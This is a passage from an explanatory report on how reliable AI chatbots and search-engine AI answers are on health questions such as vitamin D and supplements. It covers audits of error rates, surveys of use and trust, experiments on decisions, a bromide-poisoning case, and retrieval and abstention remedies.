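A system can give few commercial links and still answer badly. Grok had the fewest commercial links in this audit, but in the BMJ Open audit, which included questions about stem cells, it produced more highly problematic answers than chance would predict. These results don't conflict, because the audits measured different things and used different questions and versions of Grok.

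The stem cell figures describe only the links, not what the answers said. A chatbot might link to a clinic but warn that its treatment is unproven, and that would be less worrying than repeating the clinic's claims. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, was concerned that chatbots present information as "a sort of ground truth" with a small link to a source that looks reputable. Clinics make this worse by writing in the language of research.

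Some businesses seem to have attracted links without selling stem cells. About 17% of the for-profit links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. This tactic is likely to work well on AI systems, because the models Wan and colleagues tested gave more weight to passages that closely matched the question.

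A supplement shop has the same reason to publish a page on whether vitamin D prevents colds. The rates for stem cells may not apply to vitamin D, because it has far more independent research and public guidance. But Hu and colleagues found that featured snippets on pregnancy and baby care came from business and shopping sites significantly more often than ordinary results did, and a snippet from a shop gives only the shop's view.

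Among the sites that appeared most often in the pregnancy audit, those with low credibility were more common in Google's overviews than in its snippets, but less common than in its ordinary results. The researchers put social media and online shops in this group, which made up 17% of the sources in overviews, 9% in snippets and 35% in ordinary results. They also report that low- and medium-credibility sites together made up nearly half of the sources in overviews and snippets, though the medium group includes Wikipedia, non-profit organisations and commercial health sites such as Healthline.

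Xu and colleagues found a similar advantage for overviews on health topics, where social media and other user-generated sites supplied 10.7% of the overviews' sources and 26.7% of the links on the first page. But the overviews' sources were no better than the first few links, which are the only ones many people click. Across all topics, the top three links scored slightly higher for credibility (0.753, compared with 0.736 for the overviews' sources, on a scale from 0 to 1).

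### How newer systems perform

Several audits from late 2026 are more encouraging. In November, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four systems on 11 questions about a wrist ligament and cartilage injury. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no clinical errors. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four answers with an inaccurate or misleading statement, for a total of 8 out of 44 answers (18.2%). No answer met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice.

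A perfect score on 11 questions is encouraging but weak evidence of accuracy. A system that makes a mistake in a quarter of its answers would still answer 11 questions without one about 4% of the time (0.75¹¹). The wrist questions also came from a specialised field where, unlike in nutrition, few people have anything to sell or a theory to promote.

Products designed for health may do better than general chatbots. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, October 2026) describes a study in Nature in which Google's health agent outperformed Gemini on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17% of its summaries.

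Audits rarely include human answers, which makes it hard to judge how bad an error rate is. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared chatbots' answers about weight-loss surgery with those of human experts. Its raters marked an answer as incorrect if it was inaccurate or left out key information. They marked 5.4% of the chatbots' answers as incorrect, compared with 17.3% of the experts'. About 2.7% of the chatbots' answers and 9.8% of the experts' were potentially harmful or misleading. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, made no errors.

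The experts may have lost marks for being brief, since the scoring penalised omissions and chatbots tend to write at length. A doctor who answers briefly can also expect the patient to ask a follow-up question. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that people would be better off asking a person just because chatbots make some errors.

### Why the error rates differ so widely

The main results make more sense once it is clear what each test counted. They look impossible to reconcile if each one is read as an estimate of how often AI gets health questions wrong.

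| Test | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five chatbots, prompts designed to invite errors, 2025 | Answer could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 49.6% of answers |
| AI Overviews and featured snippets on pregnancy and baby care, 2025 | The two answers were inconsistent | 32.3% of pairs |
| Seven older models, yes-or-no questions | Answer didn't match the recorded one | About 20% of answers |
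| Four chatbots on a wrist injury, 2026 | Answer contained an inaccurate or misleading statement | 18.2% of answers |
| AI Overviews on trending topics, 2026 | Cited pages didn't support the claim | 11.0% of claims |
| AI Overviews with Gemini 3, short factual questions, 2026 | Wrong answer | 9% of answers |
| Chatbots on weight-loss surgery, older models | Answer was inaccurate or left out key information | 5.4% of answers |

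The same set of answers can have several accurate failure rates, depending on whether a study counts claims or whole answers and how it defines a failed answer. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58.1% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. In 2.7% of the overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

Failure rates depend just as much on what counts as a failure. The rosacea study cites an audit by Draelos and colleagues, who graded four chatbots' replies to patients seeking medical advice. They found 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic and 5% unsafe, compared with 43.2% and 13% for Llama. The unsafe rate is the better measure of whether chatbots endanger patients, and the problematic rate is the better measure of whether their answers are good.

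The choice of questions may have the largest effect. In the BMJ Open audit, a quarter of the chatbots' answers were problematic on two topics, and two thirds were problematic on the other three, though the chatbots were the same. An auditor could get almost any result in between by changing the mix of topics. Hostile and easy prompts are both acceptable in principle. Hostile prompts show how a system fails under pressure, which matters because some people do ask which supplements are best. They can't show how often the average user gets a bad answer.

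The studies also graded answers in different ways. The BMJ Open audit had experts judge possible harm, Xu and colleagues used a language model to compare claims with web pages, and Fernández-Pichel and colleagues checked answers against a list of correct ones. Experts notice missing context that software misses, but they also disagree more. When three people in the pregnancy audit judged whether answers were consistent, their agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two people judging relevance, which is simpler, reached 0.98.

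The products can also change faster than audits of them are published. Google's change from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 cut the share of wrong answers in Oumi's test from 15% to 9% within about four months, while the BMJ Open audit appeared 14 months after its tests. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, an audit on nerve pain in people with diabetes, therefore limits its results to the products available when its queries were run. The older error rates probably overstate how often today's best systems are wrong, but people who use free or older versions may still get answers similar in quality to those in the older tests.

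Outside researchers also have to guess what people ask. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) points out that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and no independent researcher can measure the consequences. The companies have the real questions and answers, and an error rate from a random sample of them would be more informative than any of the audits above.

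Even that sample would be hard to grade, because many health questions have no firm answer. In a study McNeil cites, only about one in ten of 1,567 interventions in Cochrane reviews had high-certainty evidence for its main outcome. Auditors need an answer to grade against, so they mostly choose questions with clear answers, and their accuracy figures come largely from these easier questions. Checking citations doesn't solve this problem, because a one-sided answer can still match its sources.

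## What do people do with the answers?

About a third of US adults now ask AI systems about their health, and most of them find the answers useful. Experiments have shown that search results can change what people believe about a treatment. The evidence is weaker on what people go on to do, and weaker still on whether they end up healthier.

### How many people ask

Estimates of how many US adults use AI for health information range from about 25% to 34%, partly because pollsters ask different questions. Gallup and West Health surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 and found that a quarter had used AI for health information or advice (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). Burke-Garcia (2025) reported a similar figure from a survey by the research organisation NORC. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, asked in early 2026 about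 use in the past year and got 32%. The highest figure comes from Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, in which 34% of adults chose at least one of eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot.

In May 2026, 29% of adults told KFF (2026) that they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Adults under 30 are still the most likely to use it (44% in Pew's survey, compared with 17% of those 65 and over). But NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the biggest recent increases were among first-time users and people aged 45 and older.

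These polls miss many people who get an AI answer without asking for one. In April 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 79% of adults were likely to look online for an answer to a health question. Of those, 65% had seen an AI-written answer above their search results. That is about half of all adults (0.79 × 0.65 = 0.51), well above the share who reported using AI for health in any of the polls.

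Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 59% told Gallup they had asked about nutrition or exercise, slightly more than had asked about symptoms. Supplements presumably fall under nutrition, but the category is too broad to show how often people ask about them.

### Do people trust what they read?

Polls differ widely on how many users trust AI for health information. In KFF's March poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information. In Gallup's survey, 33% of recent users trusted it, 34% distrusted it, and the rest did neither. The answer options probably explain much of this gap, because someone who picked Gallup's neutral option might well have told KFF they had "a fair amount" of trust.

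Strong trust is rare in both polls. Among recent users in Gallup's poll, 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information. In Annenberg's survey, 63% of people who search for health information online called AI answers "somewhat reliable" or "very reliable", but only 8% chose "very reliable".

People can also value an answer without believing it is highly accurate. In an earlier Pew survey, which Healthcare Dive reported on in April 2026, only 18% rated chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found chatbots very convenient. In Pew's June survey, 47% of people who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% found it unhelpful.

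Lukewarm trust would do little harm if people checked what they read, and many say they do. In Annenberg's survey, 65% said they always or often follow links after reading the AI answer, and 8% said they rarely or never do. These figures are self-reported, so the true rate of checking may be lower. Following a link also does little to expose a one-sided answer, because such an answer can still match its sources.

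KFF found that 56% of adults were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from an AI chatbot. Among people who use AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident, compared with 51% of everyone else. That confidence may be misplaced on contested questions, even if it is justified on others. Both VIVID passages described earlier were true, so a reader who could spot every false statement would have accepted whichever one they saw.

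KFF's summary of the same poll suggests this confidence may be why few people verify what they find on social media or from AI. But its figures on verification, such as the 36% who usually follow up with a doctor, cover only social media.

People don't seem to trust chatbots more than search engines. Mendel (2025), in *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, surveyed 281 Americans who had used both for health questions. Respondents rated the two about equally for trust and ease of use. They found chatbots less useful, but also less biased and less likely to benefit advertisers, and chatbot answers left them with fewer negative feelings. Most went to a search engine first (62%, compared with 14% for chatbots).

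The lower rating for bias is the most worrying of these results. Readers can see the advertisements and shop names on a page of search results, but a chatbot may draw on the same shops and present the information in one even-toned paragraph. However, the survey dates from February 2024, and chatbots have changed a great deal since then, so users' opinions may have changed too. Its respondents also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and such people tend to be comfortable with technology.

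KFF found that adults who use AI chatbots or social media for health information at least weekly are more likely than other adults to endorse false claims about vaccines. The comparison combines AI with social media, and people who already doubt official advice may be more likely to turn to these sources, so the finding doesn't show that chatbots spread the claims. People without a trusted healthcare provider were also more likely to endorse them, and some of these people probably use chatbots because they have nobody else to ask.

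### Can search results change a decision?

An experiment can separate the effect of information from the traits of the people who look for it. The caffeine study described earlier did this for general beliefs about a drink, and *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) did it for medical treatments.

Researchers asked 60 university students to classify each of ten treatments as helpful, unhelpful or inconclusive. The answer key, taken from Cochrane reviews, listed five treatments as helpful and five as unhelpful. Each student judged two treatments without any search results. For the other eight, the student saw a page of ten results and could click through to read them. The researchers arranged these pages so that either eight results supported the answer in the key and two opposed it, or the reverse.

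Without search results, students gave the recorded answer 43% of the time. Mostly correct results raised this to 65%. Mostly incorrect results lowered it to 23%, even though every page of them included two correct results, one of them always in the top three.

Four of the treatments were supplements or foods that people take like supplements. The table shows how often students gave the recorded answer.

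| Question | Recorded answer | No results | Mostly incorrect results | Mostly correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | No | 58% | 8% | 71% |
| Do probiotics help treat eczema? | No | 33% | 17% | 75% |
| Does cinnamon help diabetes? | No | 50% | 0% | 38% |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 67% | 38% | 79% |
| All ten treatments | | 43% | 23% | 65% |

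Each figure for a single treatment comes from only 12 or 24 students, so the differences between supplements mean little. Still, none of the 24 students who saw mostly favourable pages about cinnamon concluded that it doesn't help.

The experiment can't directly show what happens with contested questions, because all ten treatments had a recorded answer of yes or no. A student who chose "inconclusive" was therefore always marked wrong, which may have been harsh in some cases. Two researchers had sorted the Cochrane reviews into three categories for an earlier project, and a review that found too little evidence of a benefit could plausibly go under either "does not help" or "inconclusive".

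But the "inconclusive" answers are informative in themselves. Pogacar and colleagues also counted how often students chose the opposite of the recorded answer, and whatever remains must be "inconclusive":

| Search results | Recorded answer | Opposite answer | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 20% | 37% |
| Mostly incorrect | 23% | 38% | 39% |
| Mostly correct | 65% | 10% | 26% |

The students who saw mostly incorrect results were shown pages that contradicted one another, yet they were hardly any more likely to call the evidence inconclusive than students who saw no results. Many switched from one firm answer to the other. If people respond to vitamin D pages in the same way, a search that returns eight favourable pages and two unfavourable ones will convince many of them that vitamin D works, and the two unfavourable pages will add little doubt.

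The students also leaned towards optimism. Half the treatments were unhelpful, but when students had search results, they said "helps" 196 times and "does not help" only 129 times. Real search results may encourage this optimism. Pogacar and colleagues cite an earlier study of a major search engine, in which about 81% of the top ten results for questions about treatments reported that the treatment helped.

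Knowing about a treatment gave some protection against incorrect search results. When most of the results were incorrect, students who said they knew the treatment well gave the recorded answer 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The researchers chose where to divide the two groups after looking at the data, so this result needs repeating. Students also clicked on more results before correct decisions (3.7 on average) than before decisions that were the opposite of the truth (3.0). Reading more pages may have helped, or more careful students may have both read more and judged better.

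An AI answer could make the effect of biased results larger or smaller. It saves people from clicking, so they may never see the two dissenting pages. But a good model might recognise that the eight pages are wrong, which most of the students could not do. Pogacar and colleagues tested lists of links years before AI Overviews existed, so their study can't show which effect is stronger.

### Why did people do worse than the chatbots they used?

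Even a chatbot that can produce the right answer may not convey it to the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the largest experiment described here, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). In the autumn of 2024, they gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of a person with a health problem, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide what kind of care the person needed, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be causing the problem. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

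The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that roughly 45% of the control group's answers included one.

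The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using a chatbot did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The transcripts show where the right answers got lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
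|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Some of the loss happened because people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the person later mentioned more symptoms, which a doctor would have asked about.

But the larger loss came after the models answered. They named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, yet only about a third of people's final answers included one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were right, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

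Command R+, which used web search, named a relevant condition in conversation slightly more often than the other two models, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions on average. This result comes from one old model, so it shows only that retrieval doesn't automatically fix the problem.

The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two participants used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

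These results suggest caution in using the audits in the previous section to judge how well people are informed, because the audits graded what the system wrote, while Bean and colleagues graded what people concluded. They also tested whether exam questions or simulated patients could replace human participants. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which people using them scored below 20%. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people did, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people found hard.

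All three models are now old, and a newer chatbot may ask better questions. The participants were also not ill. They worked from a written description and were paid £2.25. Someone with a real headache has more reason to read carefully and can answer questions that the description doesn't cover.

### Would the same thing happen with supplements?

Part of the problem should be smaller for a question about vitamin D. A diagnosis depends on facts that only the patient has, so the chatbot can't do well if the patient leaves them out. "Does vitamin D prevent colds?" is nearly complete as it stands. Knowing the person's age, or whether a blood test has shown a deficiency, might still help, but the chatbot can give a reasonable answer without either.

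The other part of the problem, which could be just as bad, is that people in the experiment often read a correct suggestion and didn't use it. A good answer about vitamin D consists mostly of qualifications, such as how small the benefit may be, and someone could read them all and remember only "may prevent infections". The diagnosis study didn't measure this, because naming a condition is a different task from remembering how uncertain an estimate is.

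The comparison with ordinary searching could also be different for a topic like supplements. The control group had the NHS website, which is a very good source on common symptoms. A person who searches for supplements will find more pages from companies that sell them, and a chatbot might improve on that.

The scoring wouldn't transfer at all, because doctors who agree about when to call an ambulance may not agree about vitamin D.

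### What people say they did

Evidence about what people do with the answers comes mainly from their own reports. In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users said that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days. That percentage is safer to use than Gallup's projection of 14 million adults, which doesn't fit the rest of the survey. If 14 million people were 14% of recent users, there would be 100 million recent users, or well over a third of US adults, but only a quarter of adults said they had ever used AI for health.

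Skipping a visit may be good or bad. Someone who learns that a cold doesn't need antibiotics has saved time and money, while someone who ignores chest pain because a chatbot mentioned indigestion may die. The survey can't distinguish between these cases. It also relies on people to judge what they would have done without the chatbot, which is hard to know.

More people use AI alongside a doctor than instead of one. Among the recent users Gallup surveyed, 59% had used it for research before a visit and 56% after one. In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider. The other 42% may not have needed to, for example if they had only asked which foods contain zinc.

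People report benefits too. In Gallup's survey, 46% of users said AI had made them more confident when talking to a provider, 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. But patients usually can't tell whether a test was unnecessary, so some of that 19% may have avoided tests they needed. Reports of unsafe advice also depend on users' judgement. The 11% of recent users who said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe were probably at less risk from it than people who didn't recognise unsafe advice.

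For some users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all. In KFF's poll, 19% of people who used AI for health said being unable to afford a provider was a major reason, as did 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. An answer worse than a doctor's could still help these people, but it could also harm them, since they have nobody to correct it.

Doctors may not hear about the advice. Only 12% of online health searchers told Annenberg that they always or often discuss what they find with their provider, and 46% said they rarely or never do. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient takes a supplement can't check the dose or warn about an interaction with a medicine.

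### The man who replaced salt with bromide

One well-documented case links a chatbot to a serious injury from a substance a person bought and swallowed. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he did not report taking any medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

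He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. As he recovered, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He had found plenty of advice on eating less sodium but none on eating less chloride, so he experimented on himself. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

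The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, and they think this probably referred to another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. That makes his account plausible, but his chat may have included a warning that he ignored.

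When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, the company pointed to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. This is a reasonable legal position, but the terms wouldn't have helped the man because he thought he was asking about food.

A single case can show that an outcome is possible and how it might come about, but not how often it happens or whether it happens more often than with search engines or books. In this case, an answer that was true in one context may have led to harm in another, because neither the man nor the chatbot made the context clear. But the man also had a very restricted diet, distilled his own water and had already decided to cut out chloride, so he might have found bromide some other way. Journals also publish striking injuries, so a person who asked a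 chatbot about sodium bromide, read that it was poisonous and didn't buy it wouldn't appear in a case report.

The case isn't about a contested question either, since experts agree that people shouldn't put sodium bromide on food. A one-sided answer about vitamin D would usually have much milder consequences, such as money spent on capsules that do nothing or a small benefit missed. Such harms wouldn't appear in a case report, even if they affected millions of people.

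### Measuring what people do about a contested question

None of these surveys and experiments recorded whether people bought or took a supplement, or got vaccinated, after reading an AI answer. The nearest evidence on supplements is the students' opinions about treatments such as cinnamon and probiotics, which they gave in a laboratory, where their answers had no consequences for them.

Measuring the effect on health would be extremely difficult for a question like whether vitamin D prevents respiratory infections. Suppose an AI answer persuades an extra 10 in 100 readers to take vitamin D, and that vitamin D lowers the number who fall ill from 60 to 58.5 per 100, as the 2025 estimate suggests. The answer would then prevent 0.15 infections per 100 readers. A trial would need about 1.7 million people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

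Measuring what people buy would be far easier. If 30% of people chose the supplement after an ordinary web search and 40% did after an AI answer, a trial with about 350 people in each group could detect the difference. Researchers could offer each participant either a bottle of vitamin D or its price in cash. Their choices would be more convincing evidence than their answers about what they intended to do.

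The result would still need careful interpretation, because neither choice is wrong on a contested question. Researchers could make the test more useful by also asking participants how many people in 100 would avoid an infection by taking vitamin D. Going by the 2025 analysis, a well-informed person would say between zero and three, whether they took the bottle or the cash. Someone who said 30 or was certain that the number was zero would have been misled.

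## What makes such answers more reliable?

Giving the model a sound review that answers the question seems to help most. Most other remedies raise accuracy by a few percentage points on questions with known answers, and some could make answers to contested questions more one-sided.

### Finding the right review

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, measured how much the right review can help a model answer clinical questions. They used GPT-4o to turn about 8,500 Cochrane abstracts into questions with three possible answers: yes, no or not enough evidence. GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly without any documents in the prompt. They then re-asked 500 of the questions it had missed, this time adding different documents to the prompt.

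| Documents supplied | Missed questions now answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Abstract of the right Cochrane review | 79% |
| Up to three other abstracts from a PubMed search | 23% |
| A random abstract | 10% |

From these results, they estimated that GPT-5 would get 93.2% of all the questions right with the correct review and 75.2% with the PubMed search. Both estimates assume that extra documents never turn a right answer into a wrong one, and both include some luck. A random abstract can't have taught GPT-5 much, so the 10% probably reflects how much its answers vary between attempts. Without that 10%, the PubMed search would add about 4 points instead of 7.

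The answer key came from the same abstracts, so the 93.2% score mostly shows that GPT-5 can read a conclusion it is given. It is less clear how much a review helps with contested questions. When answering from memory, GPT-5 recognised only 37% of the questions whose recorded answer was "not enough evidence", and Wang and Chen don't report how much the abstracts improved this.

Jung and colleagues found a similar benefit from access to reviews. Every AI system they tested scored higher when it could read Cochrane's reviews than when the reviews were blocked. The best one, o3-deep-research, rose from 0.337 to 0.508 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gain came from copying the review's conclusion, which defeats the purpose of a reasoning test but is quite a good way to answer a patient.

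Public products don't make full use of this advantage. Jung and colleagues put the same 268 questions to Google's AI Overviews, AI Mode and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool popular with US clinicians, with nothing blocked. OpenEvidence scored 0.522, AI Overviews 0.384 and AI Mode 0.361. For each product, between 51% and 59% of answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, even though it was online. One contradicted fact in a long answer may be minor, but the result suggests publishing a good review isn't enough to make these products' answers reliable.

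The user's stated role can affect which studies a chatbot finds. In their July test of three chatbots, Liu and colleagues posed as a patient, a clinician and a researcher, and the share of Cochrane's included studies that the chatbots found varied significantly with the role.

### Ranking and filtering the evidence

When no single review answers the question, a system could rank studies roughly as reviewers do. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this with PubMed articles in *META-RAG*. Their system gives each article 1 to 7 points for its type and up to one more for being recent. A language model then judges how well the researchers ran the study, including whether they randomised and blinded it. Next, the system removes articles that disagree with the rest, and finally it compares the patients, treatment and outcomes in each remaining article with the user's situation.

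Sun and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy by up to 11.4 percentage points over choosing randomly from the retrieved articles. But the random choice left the model less accurate than it was with no articles. The table shows the results on 300 medical exam questions. The researchers tested each model in four settings and highlighted the best result, so the last column adds the average.

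| Model | No articles | META-RAG, best setting | META-RAG, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.0-8B | 38.7% | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.6% | 52.0% | 48.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 47.5% | 46.4% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 40.5% | 43.0% | 41.4% |

On average, the method changed accuracy by between −1 and +3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The models tested were small and old, and a stronger one might make better use of good evidence.

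The step that removes disagreement is a bad idea for contested questions. If four articles support a claim and one opposes it, dropping the opposing article would remove all the disagreement, so the system drops it unless its quality score is high enough. That article is probably wrong if the question comes from an exam, but on a contested question it may be the only sign of a dispute.

Filtering out irrelevant passages has better support. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked answers from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Only 22% of the 16 passages retrieved for each question were relevant, and fewer than half of the passages the models cited were relevant. Retrieval made the answers up to 6% less accurate and 5% less complete.

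The researchers then removed irrelevant passages and rewrote the questions before searching. On two difficult sets of exam questions, the two changes together improved Llama-3.1-8B's results by 12% and 8.2%, and GPT-4o's by 3.4% and 6.6%.

Kim and colleagues counted a passage as relevant if it supported part of the expert's model answer, so a good trial that contradicted that answer would count as irrelevant. A filter that followed the same rule could do well on exams and still remove trials with contrary findings from a search about vitamin D.

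### Searching for both sides

A system can also search for evidence against a claim. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, searched for each claim and for its opposite. On two sets of health claims, this raised the average accuracy of five models by only 1 to 2 percentage points, whether the evidence came from PubMed or Google. Combining PubMed, Google and Wikipedia improved accuracy very little over the best single source.

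A more careful version might do better, because some of the "opposites" did not contradict the original claims. One claim was that 5% of deaths around birth are due to low birth weight, and its supposed opposite, that 95% are not, means the same thing. Biswas and Uzuner also ranked the combined evidence by its similarity to the original claim, which may have pushed contrary passages back down the list.

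Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, used a stricter method that reserves places for each side. Software labels the top 20 search results as for, against or neutral, then gives the model two for, two against and one neutral. If either side has fewer than two results, the software searches down to the 50th.

The researchers tested this on 210 questions about disputed topics such as public policy, but not health. They first skewed the document collection by adding accurate but one-sided documents, which made up about 19% of the arguments for and against each topic. Claude Opus 4.8 then answered the questions. The table shows the share of answers in favour minus the share against, so 0 means the two were equally common.

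| Collection tilted towards | No remedy | Balancing prompt only | Reserved places only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Reserving places helped much more than asking the model to weigh both sides. Prompts also had mixed results in the tests described earlier with MedEvidence and revised guidelines, and they can't supply evidence that the search didn't find.

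A score of 0 doesn't show that any single answer was balanced, though, because the score would also be 0 if half the answers were a flat yes and half a flat no.

Reserved places would also create false balance on settled questions. If two of the top 50 pages about vaccines and autism claim a link, the rule would give that 4% of pages two of the five places. For vitamin D, it might pick two pages from 2021 and two from 2025, making a small change in the estimate look like a major dispute. It would be safer to reserve places for separate studies or reviews, and only after checking their quality.

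### Pointing out contradictions

Another option is to detect conflicts between the retrieved pages and tell the model about them. Liu and colleagues did this with ConflictScore, and their best result was the 4-point gain described earlier. Two open models gained a little over 2 points, but telling them to consider the evidence carefully was enough to produce more than half of that gain.

Comparing every claim with every page is slow. An answer with ten claims and nine sources needs 90 comparisons. In one of the researchers' runs, checking a single claim against its documents took about ten seconds. A company could run the checks in parallel, but it would still have to pay for them.

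Discarding contradictory passages doesn't seem to make answers more reliable, though it would take less work. In the experiment by Javadi and colleagues, answers based on the least contradictory abstracts were worse than those based on the best-ranked ones. Discarding passages would also hide the dispute on a contested question. Han and colleagues instead suggest rewriting the conflicting pages, before the model answers, as one summary that states the disagreement. They leave testing this to future work.

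### Declining to answer

If the evidence is still poor, a system can abstain, or decline to answer when the risk of error is high. But confidence alone couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones when Han and colleagues' six small models had only an incorrect page to draw on.

The researchers therefore combined confidence with a second number, the predicted risk that the model is confidently wrong:

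score = 0.5 × confidence − 0.5 × risk

A simple statistical model estimates the risk that the AI is confidently wrong, based on the AI's confidence and the content of the question and retrieved pages. It learns from past examples in which the AI was wrong but more than 70% confident.

Suppose a model is 95% confident in one answer with a risk of 0.8, and 75% confident in another with a risk of 0.1. The first answer scores 0.475 − 0.4 = 0.075, and the second scores 0.375 − 0.05 = 0.325. The system would answer the second question first, although the model is less confident about it.

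When the models were given only an incorrect page, this score beat confidence alone by 7 percentage points if they answered about three quarters of the questions, 20 points if they answered half, and 33 points if they answered a quarter. When they were given both pages with the incorrect one first, the gains were 4, 10 and 14 points.

Abstaining also withholds correct answers. When Llama-3.1-8B was given both pages with the incorrect one first, it got about 62% of all questions right. At the strictest setting, it answered 30% of the questions and got 89% of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 35 fewer wrong answers, but also about 35 fewer right ones. This might be a good trade for questions about drug doses, but for vitamin D and colds, abstaining would probably just send people to another website.

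The method also had an advantage in testing that a live system wouldn't have. Han and colleagues trained a separate risk detector for each condition, so the one they tested on incorrect pages had been trained only on incorrect pages. A live system couldn't select a detector this way because its pages aren't labeled as correct or incorrect.

The researchers also trained a detector to predict when confidence would be much lower than it had been with the correct page, instead of training it directly on the models' errors. With only an incorrect page, this detector ranked a right answer above a wrong one 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Neither version's results show how well a single detector would work with a realistic mixture of good and bad pages.

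The gains may also be overestimated because the benchmark's 920 pairs of pages cover only 81 questions. If pairs about the same question ended up in both the training and test data, the detector may have partly learned which questions the models get wrong.

The more basic problem with contested questions is that the detector needs examples of wrong answers, and nobody can label "vitamin D prevents a few colds" as right or wrong. A low score might be more useful as a signal to search again or report both sides. Google used a much cruder form of abstention when it removed two AI Overviews about liver tests, and it did so only after a newspaper complained.

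### Showing uncertainty and sources

A system that does answer can warn people that it may be wrong. Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such warnings in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a study of 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

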